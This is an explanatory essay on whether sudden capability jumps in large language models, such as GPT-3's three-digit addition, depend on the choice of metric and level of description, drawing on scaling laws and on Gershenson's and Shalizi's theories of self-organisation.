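# Are sudden capability gains in large AI models relative to the observer, and can they be forecast from smaller-scale measures?

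## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers often train the same design in several sizes. On most tests, the larger models do somewhat better than the smaller ones. But on some tests, the small models fail almost completely and a larger one mostly succeeds, with little in between. A standard example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested every size on 2,000 addition problems, with both numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. Fifty worked examples preceded each problem, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right.

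| Parameters | Sums answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% |

Of the 2,000 sums, the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 right, the 13-billion-parameter model 168 and the largest about 1,600. Memorisation does not explain the result. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the test problems in the training text, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating. The score does depend on the prompt, and the largest model's fell to 65.5% with a single worked example and 34.2% with none.

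### How a language model learns

Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually follows would have received a higher probability. Every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way, with no separate training in arithmetic. Developers call this stage pretraining because they usually train the model further afterwards, for instance to follow instructions.

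The pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 1 in 2, and 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model has not trained on, and a lower average is better.

Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. They also fix a seed, the number that determines the run's random choices, such as the starting parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same model size and data but produce different networks. Researchers test a finished model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a metric, the rule that turns answers into a score. One widely used collection is BIG-bench. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models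 Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks.

### Why the loss falls smoothly

Addition scores leapt across the GPT-3 family, but the loss did nothing of the kind. It followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the training effort. The usual form is

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

where a stands for the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power, E is a floor below which the loss will not go, and k and α are constants fitted to the measurements. If one subtracts the floor and plots the rest on logarithmic axes, the result is close to a straight line. The exponent α tends to be small. With α at 0.05, to take a round figure, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving it takes a millionfold increase. Brown and colleagues found that the trend which earlier work had established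 held for another two orders of magnitude of computing power, with only slight deviations. The formula remains a summary of measurements, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, treats it as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions give different slopes.

The loss changes smoothly partly because it is an average over an enormous number of small predictions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day.

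Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at the individual days, so to speak. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token of a fixed test text. On a typical token the loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training and levelled off. The drops had much the same shape whenever they came, and what varied was the timing. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer later, in numbers that themselves followed a power law. In symbols, the rate at which the total loss falls at point a is roughly

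∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

where g is the common shape of a drop and p(τ) is the share of tokens whose drop centres on τ. The sum reproduced the measured curve along training time, and also when Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data and the size of the model, over more than 110 runs with up to 6 billion parameters. In runs with different seeds, the same token tended to drop at about the same point.

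So the total loss can fall smoothly even if the loss on individual tokens drops abruptly. However, the S-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to each token is a convenient way to extract the main drop from noisy data, and they do not present it as the exact course of learning. A token is also much smaller than a task, so a quick drop in the loss on one word of one sentence does not show whether the ability to add arrives quickly.

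Averaging explains why the curve is smooth, but researchers still disagree about why it is a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular suggestion, that the power law in the loss comes from power laws already present in the data, such as the way a few words are very common and most are rare. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes that idea quantitative. It predicts the data-scaling exponent from how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context grows and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) studies a rival mechanism, in which the network's own non-linear parts produce a power law even from data that contain none. A forecaster can use the law without settling this, but knowing where it comes from would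 make it easier to judge how far it extends.

### What "emergent" means

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named cases like three-digit addition "emergent abilities" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and add that nobody would have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this definition as the most used in the academic literature. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Chance is close to zero for addition and 25% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Ganguli and colleagues report that DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

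Describing a capability gain as sharp and unpredictable makes two claims, and either can be true without the other. Sharpness means that a score rises a lot over a short range of model size. Unpredictability means that no one could have forecast the rise. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. A score could also rise gradually and still surprise forecasters, if they had no reason to expect it to start rising when it did. Wei and colleagues infer unpredictability from an ability's absence in small models. That absence strictly implies only that extrapolating the small models' scores on the same task gives no warning, and some other measurement of those models might give one.

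It is hard to judge from the GPT-3 table how sharp the jump is, because the steepest part of the curve falls in a thirteenfold gap between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, with no model in between. Accounts also differ on where the jump lies. Brown and colleagues put it between those two models. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion, and Quanta Magazine wrote that GPT-3 could suddenly add at this size, although the model got eleven sums in twelve wrong. They disagree about whether a model has the ability once it scores above zero or only once it is right most of the time. Brown and colleagues also report only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found on several other tasks that some random seeds give a smooth trend and others an abrupt one, so a second 13-billion-parameter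 model might have scored rather differently.

The threshold for an ability can also change. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower it, and later models support this. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 98.5% to 100% of simple addition problems correctly. A GPT-3 model of nearly the same size got less than 1% right in Brown and colleagues' test, though the two tests differ.

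Whether a gain is unpredictable always depends on the method of prediction. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says that scaling laws generally predict only pretraining loss, and that researchers mostly cannot predict when models will start to show a specific skill. It also describes a forecasting exercise on two tasks. On the only task with an available result, GPT-4 had already exceeded the consensus forecast for 2025 by early 2023. Forecasts can be too low in this way whether or not performance rises sharply.

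### Two meanings of "scale"

Wei and colleagues use "scale" to mean the size of the training effort in computing power, parameters and data. Researchers who study complex systems often use it to mean how finely someone describes a system. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2018), a review, uses it this way when describing an observer who sees a pattern at a higher scale and is also interested in what happens at a lower one. With a flock of birds, the higher scale is the flock and the lower one is the individual bird.

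Describing a system at a different level of detail does not change the system. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a fluid, which can be described by the position and momentum of each molecule or only by bulk properties such as total mass and pressure. Going from a 13-billion to a 175-billion-parameter model does change the system, because the two models are different networks trained separately. It helps to use "model scale" for the size of the training effort and "level of description" for how detailed the account is.

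The two meanings are easy to confuse because "emergence" is used for both. For Krakauer and colleagues, a system shows emergence when a coarser description of it becomes available that still predicts what it will do. That description need not appear suddenly. For language models, they would use the word only when a model succeeds at a task and also forms new coarse-grained representations inside its network. By that standard, the jump from 8% to 80% is not yet evidence of emergence, however sharp it is.

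The phrase "lower-scale measure" inherits the ambiguity, and in practice it covers three different things.

Smaller-scale measures are most often the scores of smaller models on the same task. These scores take relatively little compute to obtain, but using them to forecast a larger model's performance assumes that models in the same family behave alike across sizes.

A smaller-scale measure can also be the score of an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. A checkpoint has as many parameters as the finished model but has seen less data. Forecasters can use checkpoints only once training is under way, when the developer has already committed to the model's size.

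"Smaller-scale measure" can also mean a finer-grained quantity, such as the per-token probability. For the sum 345 + 678, one can record whether the model wrote 1023, or how much probability it gave to each token of that answer. Recording the probabilities describes the same model at a finer level, and it works on a network of any size. But someone still has to work out what those probabilities imply for the number of sums the model will get right.

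Researchers often combine these. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) takes checkpoints from partway through training and scores them on multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option, and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. To interpret a report that a small-scale measure did or did not predict an ability, a reader needs to know which of these the researchers varied.

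### The question

The question is whether a sudden capability gain is a property of the network or of the way someone chooses to describe it. Some researchers hold that the choice of metric creates the jumps, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the matter as contested. An older debate about self-organisation offers a way to think about it. On one account, due mainly to the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson, calling a system self-organising means adopting a perspective on it for some purpose. The two cases look similar, but a jump in a test score may not depend on an observer in the same sense.

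The other half of the question is what the answer would change for a forecaster. This matters in practice because, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, addition is harmless but a harmful ability could appear in the same way, absent from every small model that a developer has tested. Someone in 2020 with only the six smallest GPT-3 models might have wanted to know whether a model with 175 billion parameters would be able to add. The loss lies on a nearly straight line. The addition scores rise sixfold, from 3 correct sums in 2,000 to 18, but the rise looks flat on any graph with 100% at the top. What should that person measure next, and would it help to know whether the coming jump is a property of the network or of the test?

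## When is it useful to call a system self-organising?

Scientists call a system self-organising when order appears in it without being imposed from outside. Starlings form a flock without a leader, and a thin layer of liquid heated from below can form regular rolling currents without being stirred. This definition is difficult to apply because two people can measure the same system correctly and still disagree about whether it is becoming more ordered. Gershenson's account of self-organisation starts from that fact.

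### Ashby's argument and Beer's ice cream

The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby coined the term "self-organizing system" in 1947 for deterministic machines that could change their own organisation. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can do this.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in his notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a system from its present state to its next one. To reorganise itself, a system would have to change that rule. But if the change depends on the system's own state, a single larger rule, which never changes, describes its behaviour before and after. A heating system that runs differently in winter and summer, for example, follows one programme that covers both seasons. If the change depends on an outside input, the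 system did not reorganise *itself*. If we count the source of that input as part of the system, a fixed rule governs the enlarged system.

Shalizi doubts that this is what most people mean by self-organisation, and he is probably right. Still, the argument shows that whether a system counts as self-organising depends on where someone draws its boundary and what they count as its organisation. Ashby similarly expected much of the theory of organisation to deal with properties that are "not intrinsic to the thing" but "relational between observer and thing".

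Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, added purpose to the things an observer brings. His example was an ice cream taken out of the freezer. Gershenson has retold it twice, with opposite conclusions. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, which he wrote with Francis Heylighen in 2003, the melting ice cream becomes disorganised with respect to its purpose, because it is supposed to be icy, but more ordered physically, because it is reaching equilibrium with the room. In his later version, it becomes disorganised physically, because its entropy rises, but more organised with respect to its purpose, because it is approaching a pleasant temperature for eating.

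Both versions illustrate Beer's point that whether the ice cream counts as self-organising depends on the purpose. Together they also show that "the ice cream is self-organising" conveys little until the speaker says what the ice cream is for and which physical quantity counts as order.

### One change, several verdicts

*When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* makes the point without any appeal to purpose, using a small calculation. The usual way to make "order" precise is to treat it as the opposite of entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a system's state:

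H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each state, and the sum runs over all states. Two equally likely states give an entropy of 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a system whose state is certain has an entropy of 0. By this measure, a system organises itself if its entropy falls without outside direction.

Suppose a system has four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, with initial probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Its entropy is 0.33 + 0.53 + 0.33 + 0.53, or 1.72 bits. Later the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the entropy is 1.97 bits. Entropy has risen, so the system has become less ordered.

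Now suppose an observer does not distinguish a1 from a2, or b1 from b2. This is coarse-graining, the grouping of detailed states into broader ones. The observer sees only two states, A and B, and the probability of each is the sum of the probabilities of its detailed states. A and B start at 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, and end at 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.97 bits. Because entropy has fallen, the system has become more ordered to this observer.

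Another observer might group a1 with b1, and a2 with b2. The probabilities of the two groups then go from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5, and entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit. Under the remaining pairing, a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, the probabilities and entropy don't change.

| Description | Entropy at start (bits) | Entropy at end (bits) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.72 | 1.97 | Less ordered |
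| a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | More ordered |
| a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | Less ordered |
| a1 with b2, a2 with b1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No change |

These observers are all correct, because each measures uncertainty about something different. Suppose the letter stands for which of two rooms a cat is in, and the digit for whether it is awake (1) or asleep (2). At the start the cat is equally likely to be in either room and is asleep with probability 0.8. Later it is in room b with probability 0.6 and asleep with probability 0.5. An observer who tracks only the room has become slightly more certain, while one who tracks only sleep has become much less certain. The room and the sleeping are statistically independent, so their entropies add up to the entropy of the full description, which is 1.00 + 0.72 = 1.72 at the start and 0.97 + 1.00 = 1.97 at the end.

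The answer depends on which properties a description keeps, as well as on its level of detail. The two middle rows of the table are equally coarse but give opposite answers. Gershenson and Heylighen describe these rows as showing two aspects of one system, and find the same contrast in a simulated swarm. The agents start scattered and motionless, then move towards the centre at varying speeds, adjusting to avoid collisions. The entropy of position falls because the agents become more concentrated, while the entropy of velocity rises because their velocities become more varied.

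They also give a general condition for systems that jump between states with fixed probabilities. It uses the sum, for each state, of the probabilities of jumping into it from every state, including itself. If this sum is 1 for every state, entropy can never fall. If it is above 1 for some states, probability tends to collect in them. Suppose a system in state x stays there half the time and otherwise moves to y, while a system in y moves to x only one time in ten. The sums are 0.6 for x and 1.4 for y. If the system is equally likely to start in either state, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 after one step and eventually settles at 0.65. But if it is certain to start in y, entropy rises from 0 to the same 0.65. So whether the system counts as self-organising depends on where it started, even when the description is held fixed.

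Ashby had noticed a cruder form of the problem. In a 1961 handout, quoted by the Principia Cybernetica Web, he tied self-organisation to rising redundancy, which compares a system's entropy with the highest entropy it could have. Adding possible states to the description can raise redundancy even when the system's behaviour hasn't changed. If someone added four states that the system never enters, the maximum in the example above would go from 2 bits to 3, and the system would look more orderly. Ashby therefore counted only increases that come from a fall in entropy. That rules out changing the list of states partway through, but it doesn't help in choosing the original list.

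The calculation proves that whether a system counts as self-organising can depend on how we describe it. Gershenson and Heylighen go further and claim that any dynamical system can count as self-organising, even a gas that spreads evenly through its container. This claim also depends on a convention they take from Ashby and Beer, that we may call whatever state the system settles into "organised", and a reader can reject that convention while accepting the calculation.

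### The usefulness test

If nearly everything qualifies as self-organising, the label cannot sort systems into kinds. Gershenson accepts this. *Self-organizing systems* (Gershenson, 2025) offers what he calls a personal account, and its preprint, *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), proposes asking when it is useful to describe a system as self-organising, rather than whether it is (the pragmatic account). His short answer is that the description is useful to someone who wants to relate the behaviour of the parts to the behaviour of the whole.

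He contrasts two questions about a society. The first is how its norms work. People's interactions produce norms, which then affect how people behave, so understanding them requires looking at both the individuals and the society. Calling the society self-organising draws attention to how these two levels affect each other. The second question is the average height of the population. This is also a fact about the whole that depends on the individuals, but one can calculate it by adding up heights and dividing, without considering how people interact, so calling the society self-organising would not help.

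The society is the same in both cases and only the question has changed, so the test does not classify norms and height as different kinds of thing. A historian who asks why average height rose over a century might well need to know how people shared food or whom they married, and then both levels would matter again.

Gershenson also distinguishes self-organising systems from centralised and merely distributed ones. In a centralised system, one or a few elements control the rest. In a merely distributed system, each element does its share of a task without needing to interact with the others, as when clerks each count one pile of ballots. It is useful to call a system self-organising when its elements have to interact to produce the overall result.

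The benefit of calling a system self-organising is clearest in engineering. Gershenson and colleagues, who worked on crowding in the Mexico City metro, could not change the passengers but could change how they interacted. In 2016 they introduced a scheme to regulate boarding and alighting. An engineer who described only the metro's total throughput, or only individual passengers, would have missed this option.

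This test is loose, though, because Gershenson does not say how useful a description has to be, or compared with what. In the metro example, one can at least check whether passengers move faster. But when a description is meant only to explain, someone can always say that the two-level story helped them understand, and it is hard to see what would prove them wrong.

### Choosing a level

When several descriptions of a system are available, Gershenson and Heylighen (2003) suggest choosing the one that makes its behaviour easiest to predict. They propose measuring this by conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the present one. They would then choose the level of description where this uncertainty is lowest.

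Suppose that, in the four-state example, the letter switches at every step and a coin toss sets the digit. An observer who records both can predict the next letter but not the next digit, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit for an observer who records only the digit, but 0 for one who records only the letter. Under the rule, the observer should therefore record only the letter, which seems right because only the letter follows a regular pattern.

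But the conditional entropy is also 0 if someone lumps all four states together and predicts that the system will be in one of them, because that prediction never fails. Shalizi and Moore point out this trick in *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003) and dismiss it because such a description captures nothing important about the system. At the other extreme, describing every detail of a fully deterministic system also gives a conditional entropy of 0. The rule as stated therefore doesn't distinguish a good description from one that includes no detail or all of it.

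Shalizi and Cristopher Moore propose a fix based on what fraction of the information in a description helps to predict the future of the quantities described. They call this fraction the description's predictive efficiency. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon held at fixed temperature and pressure, in which only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the molecules' state even a nanosecond later. Over a millisecond the efficiency would be practically zero. By this measure the coarse description is better than the fine one, although it contains far less information. They add that some coarse descriptions are less efficient than the fine ones they come from.

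This partly replaces "useful" with a number. The number still depends on taking prediction as the purpose, and someone has to decide what to predict and how far ahead.

### Is self-organisation everywhere, or in the telling?

Gershenson's two texts do not quite agree on whether self-organisation exists without an observer. The 2003 paper calls self-organisation a way of modelling systems, not a class of systems, but denies that it therefore depends on there being an observer, and concludes that "self-organization is everywhere". *Self-Organizing Systems* goes further, calling self-organisation a narrative and "not a property of systems per se".

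Gershenson and Heylighen defend the earlier position by distinguishing what a thing is for an observer from what it is in itself. A cell is a collection of molecules for one observer and a living structure for another, and in itself it is both and more. Similarly, they say, any dynamical system is in itself both self-organising and self-disorganising, because observers could describe it as either. But if every dynamical system has both properties, we learn nothing about a particular system by being told that it is self-organising in this sense, so the later text loses little by giving up the claim.

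But the word "narrative" wrongly suggests that the storyteller decides the answer. In the entropy example, people can choose whether to track the cat's room or its sleep, but once they choose the room, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 however they tell the story. Similarly, whether a town is far away depends on where one is standing, but the distance from any given spot is not a matter of opinion. Ashby's word "relational" fits this better than "subjective". The later text is also milder elsewhere, calling self-organisation only partially subjective and saying that observers should agree on a shared description.

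The two texts are also in tension over causation between levels. The usefulness test relies on influence in both directions, with people making norms and norms shaping people. But in 2003 Gershenson and Heylighen rejected the idea that one level causes changes in another, because they saw the levels as two descriptions of the same thing. They said the levels are only correlated, so an observer who knows the conditions at one level can expect certain properties at the other. The test still holds if we read it as saying that knowing a norm helps predict what an individual will do, whether or not the norm is a separate cause.

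### When emergence is the opposite

Gershenson's use of "emergence" can mislead readers who know the term from research on language models, or from most other fields. He describes it as information present at one scale and absent at another. For example, someone could know everything about single carbon atoms and still not know whether they formed graphite or diamond, which differ in how the atoms are arranged.

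*Self-Organizing Systems* uses the same entropy formula to measure emergence and self-organisation. High entropy means a lot of new information, and hence a lot of emergence, while low entropy means a lot of organisation, so the two are opposites by this measure. A string of coin tosses has the most emergence and no organisation, and an endless row of ones has the reverse. The paper acknowledges that this may seem contradictory, since people usually find the two together, and treats complexity as a balance between them.

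The measure doesn't fit the carbon example well. Diamond is supposed to illustrate emergence, but its atoms are arranged so regularly that the formula should give it high organisation and little emergence. Gershenson would presumably answer that only the information missing from the other scale should count, but the formula doesn't make that restriction by itself. Other researchers use the term in nearly the opposite way. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse description emerges from a finer one if it is *more* efficient to predict, and Krakauer and colleagues also look for a coarser description that still predicts. So "emerged" may mean that something became harder to predict or easier, depending on who uses the word.

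### Shalizi's alternative: a rise in complexity

Shalizi has long wanted a definition of self-organisation that can rule systems out. In *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (2004), Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger complain that researchers have no standard for self-organisation beyond recognising it when they see it, which makes a theory impossible. They want a standard that is mathematically exact and can be applied to data.

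They reject entropy altogether as a measure of organisation. Some magnetic materials at low temperature have very low entropy and no discernible organisation. Living things are highly organised but are never in low-entropy states, and some biological structures even form because forming them raises entropy. If they are right, the 2003 example shows that entropy depends on the description, but it doesn't show that organisation does.

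Their replacement is statistical complexity, the least amount of information about a system's past that one needs in order to predict its future as well as possible. One finds it as follows:

1. List the pasts that the system has had.
2. For each past, work out the probabilities of the various futures.
3. Put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities. These groups are the causal states.
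4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the probability of causal state s.

A run of coin tosses has a complexity of zero, because every past gives the same forecast and so all pasts belong to one group. A system that never changes also has a complexity of zero. A system that alternates between two states has a complexity of 1 bit, because forecasting it requires knowing which state it is in. Complexity is therefore low for both pure disorder and pure uniformity, and high for intricate behaviour in between. A system has self-organised over some period if its complexity has risen and outside influences did not cause all of the rise.

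They do this point by point for a system spread out in space. A point's past is everything that could have influenced it, and its future is everything it could influence.

Shalizi and colleagues tested the measure on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by a simple rule. Each cell has one of four colours, arranged in a cycle, and moves on to the next colour if at least T of its neighbours already have it. From a random start, the cells flicker in small local patterns with T = 1, large rotating spirals take over the grid with T = 2, waves form and break up with T = 3, and the grid freezes into blocks of solid colour with T = 4. The spirals look the most organised, followed by the breaking waves. The researchers therefore expected complexity to rise from zero and level off, ending highest for T = 2 and second highest for T = 3.

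They found this when they averaged 30 runs at each setting on a grid of 300 by 300 cells. The measure also placed the frozen blocks above the local flickering, although the two could not be ranked by eye. For T = 3 the curve dipped slightly after its peak, and they traced this to spirals that began to form but broke up, leaving debris that hindered other spirals.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one family of automata, whose rules the researchers knew completely. They also measured success by agreement with human judgement about which patterns look organised, so their test still depended on the observer they had removed from the definition. They could fairly reply that any definition has to fit the clear cases before anyone trusts it on unclear ones.

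The two views differ on some systems. Gershenson and Heylighen accept that a gas organises itself as it spreads through a container, if one chooses to call the even distribution ordered. Under Shalizi's definition, someone measuring the local density would find no self-organisation, because the uniform final state has a complexity of about zero. The calculation also doesn't take the purpose of an ice cream into account.

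### How much choice is left?

Shalizi and colleagues describe statistical complexity as a property of the system, not of any particular model. This is correct in one respect. For a given set of recorded variables, there is only one way to form the causal states, so two researchers with enough data will arrive at the same groups if they record the same variables.

Even a better measure of organisation depends on what one chooses to observe, as a variant of the four-state example shows. Suppose that at first a coin toss sets the letter while the digit alternates, and that later the letter alternates while a coin toss sets the digit. Complexity rises from 0 to 1 bit for someone who records only letters, falls from 1 bit to 0 for someone who records only digits, and stays at 1 bit for someone who records both. Only the first observer would conclude that the system has organised itself, so the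 verdicts conflict as they did with entropy.

Shalizi himself, in his work with Moore, agrees that an investigator begins with a partly arbitrary choice of what to observe and predict ("Nature has no preferred questions"), and that a different choice will generally lead to different causal states. But they mock the idea that "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which would follow if entropy were only a measure of someone's ignorance.

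Shalizi and Moore conclude that people choose the question, and the dynamics of the system then determine which description answers it best. Suppose someone wants to predict the position of an object moving at a steady speed. Its current position is not enough, because it could be moving either way. The investigator also needs its velocity or an earlier position, and that need comes from how objects move. In other cases, the data show that a variable can be dropped. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, last year's readings don't help predict this year's.

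In practice a few more decisions remain. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata*, a report on earlier and smaller simulations, makes predictions point by point, partly to study spatial structure and partly because predicting the whole grid at once is impractical. The calculation must also limit how far back and forward in time it looks. This did no harm with the automata, since looking further gave the same causal states. With experimental data, researchers must also decide how to divide continuous readings into separate values, which the paper acknowledges raises important issues. This decision doesn't arise with the automata, because each cell already has one of four colours.

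Gershenson and Shalizi therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both accept that whether a system counts as self-organising depends on the choice of variables. Gershenson also lets the observer decide what counts as organised and whether the label is worth using. Shalizi fixes the meaning of "organised", so the observer decides only what to measure and predict, and a claim that a system is self-organising can turn out to be wrong. Gershenson's approach, however, covers cases where people care about a function that a measure of complexity would not pick out, such as moving passengers through a station.

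Neither has a good way to decide whether a system organised itself when it receives structured input from outside. In his notebook *Self-Organization* (1997, last updated 2025), Shalizi says he has only the vaguest notion of how to tell a system that organised itself from one that something else organised. He and his colleagues suggest replacing the input with noise that has similar statistics and seeing how much of the rise in complexity disappears, but they did not try it. He lists learning, with or without instruction, among the hard cases. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human text, and Gershenson wrote that it remains to be seen whether calling them self-organising would bring any benefit.

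## How far does the choice of metric create the jumps?

If one person scores language models' arithmetic by counting the sums that are completely right, and another counts the wrong digits in the same answers, the first may see a sudden jump where the second sees steady progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from any abrupt change in the models.

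Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make many small gains look like emergence, though they thought this was an incomplete explanation at best. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it in three ways.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument starts from the scaling law for the loss. In its simplest form, with no floor, the average loss per token of a model with N parameters is

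loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss falls as N grows. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, the per-token probability is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

This also changes smoothly, rising towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns a point only if every token is right. If a mistake on one token makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of earning the point is

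exact match ≈ p(N)^L

The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is L × (1 − p(N)), which is a straight-line function of p. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give:

| Per-token probability | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token probability of being correct from 0.50 to 0.80 cuts the average number of errors from five to two, but lifts the exact-match score only from 0.1% to 11%. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the average from one error to 0.1 and lifts the score from 35% to 90%. Most of the reduction in token errors therefore happens while the exact-match score is still low. The effect is stronger for longer answers. At a per-token probability of 0.90, a model gets two-token answers right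 81% of the time and 50-token answers right about 0.5% of the time.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

For the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. When they scored the models by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the models improved gradually with size. Answer length also had roughly the predicted effect. Each extra digit multiplied the exact-match score by a similar factor and added a similar amount to the edit distance.

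The strongest part of the case is that the answers were identical, so only the scoring can account for the difference between the two graphs. It is less certain how smooth the second graph is, because it has only four points and the last two models differ 26-fold in size. Berti and colleagues see irregularities in the edit-distance curves and object that the claimed match with the formula has no error bounds or statistical tests.

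They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. Conversely, an answer of 4999 when the sum is 5000 is off by one but has every digit wrong. Giving partial credit means deciding whether to measure closeness by matching digits or by numerical difference, and the two can rank the same answers differently.

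### Scores too low to see

A test with n problems cannot record a score between 0 and 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test, and it can hide an ability under any metric. Suppose a model gets one problem in 1,000 right on average. On a test of 100 problems, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero. On 10,000 problems, it will get about ten right, and its chance of scoring zero is less than 1 in 20,000.

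Exact match makes partial success hard to detect on a small test because it produces such low scores. A model with a per-token probability of 0.50 has an expected score of about 0.001 on ten-token answers, so it would probably get none of 100 problems right. But those 100 answers contain 1,000 tokens, and the model would get about 500 of them right, so per-token accuracy would clearly show its partial success.

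When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on more arithmetic problems, every model scored above chance on both tasks, including models that had seemed unable to do them. This result tells us more about whether gains can be predicted than about how sharp they are. Adding problems doesn't change how good a model is, so a steep curve stays steep. But it can reveal small, rising scores where there had been only zeros, and forecasters can try to extrapolate from those scores. This weakens the case for calling an ability unpredictable because small models appear to lack it.

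The graph of these results has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that such an axis creates an illusion of smoothness, because going from under 10% to nearly 100% is a significant jump however one draws it. They are right about the share of problems solved, but a forecaster still has good reason to use the logarithmic axis, because it would make the sixfold rise in three-digit addition among the smaller GPT-3 models easy to see. Changing the horizontal axis seems to matter less. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei redrew an arithmetic graph with model size on a linear instead of a logarithmic scale, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained.

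### Do jumps follow the metric or the task?

If an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric. In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps in published BIG-bench results, using an "emergence score" from earlier work. The score is roughly the gap between the best and worst results in a model family, divided by the median change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

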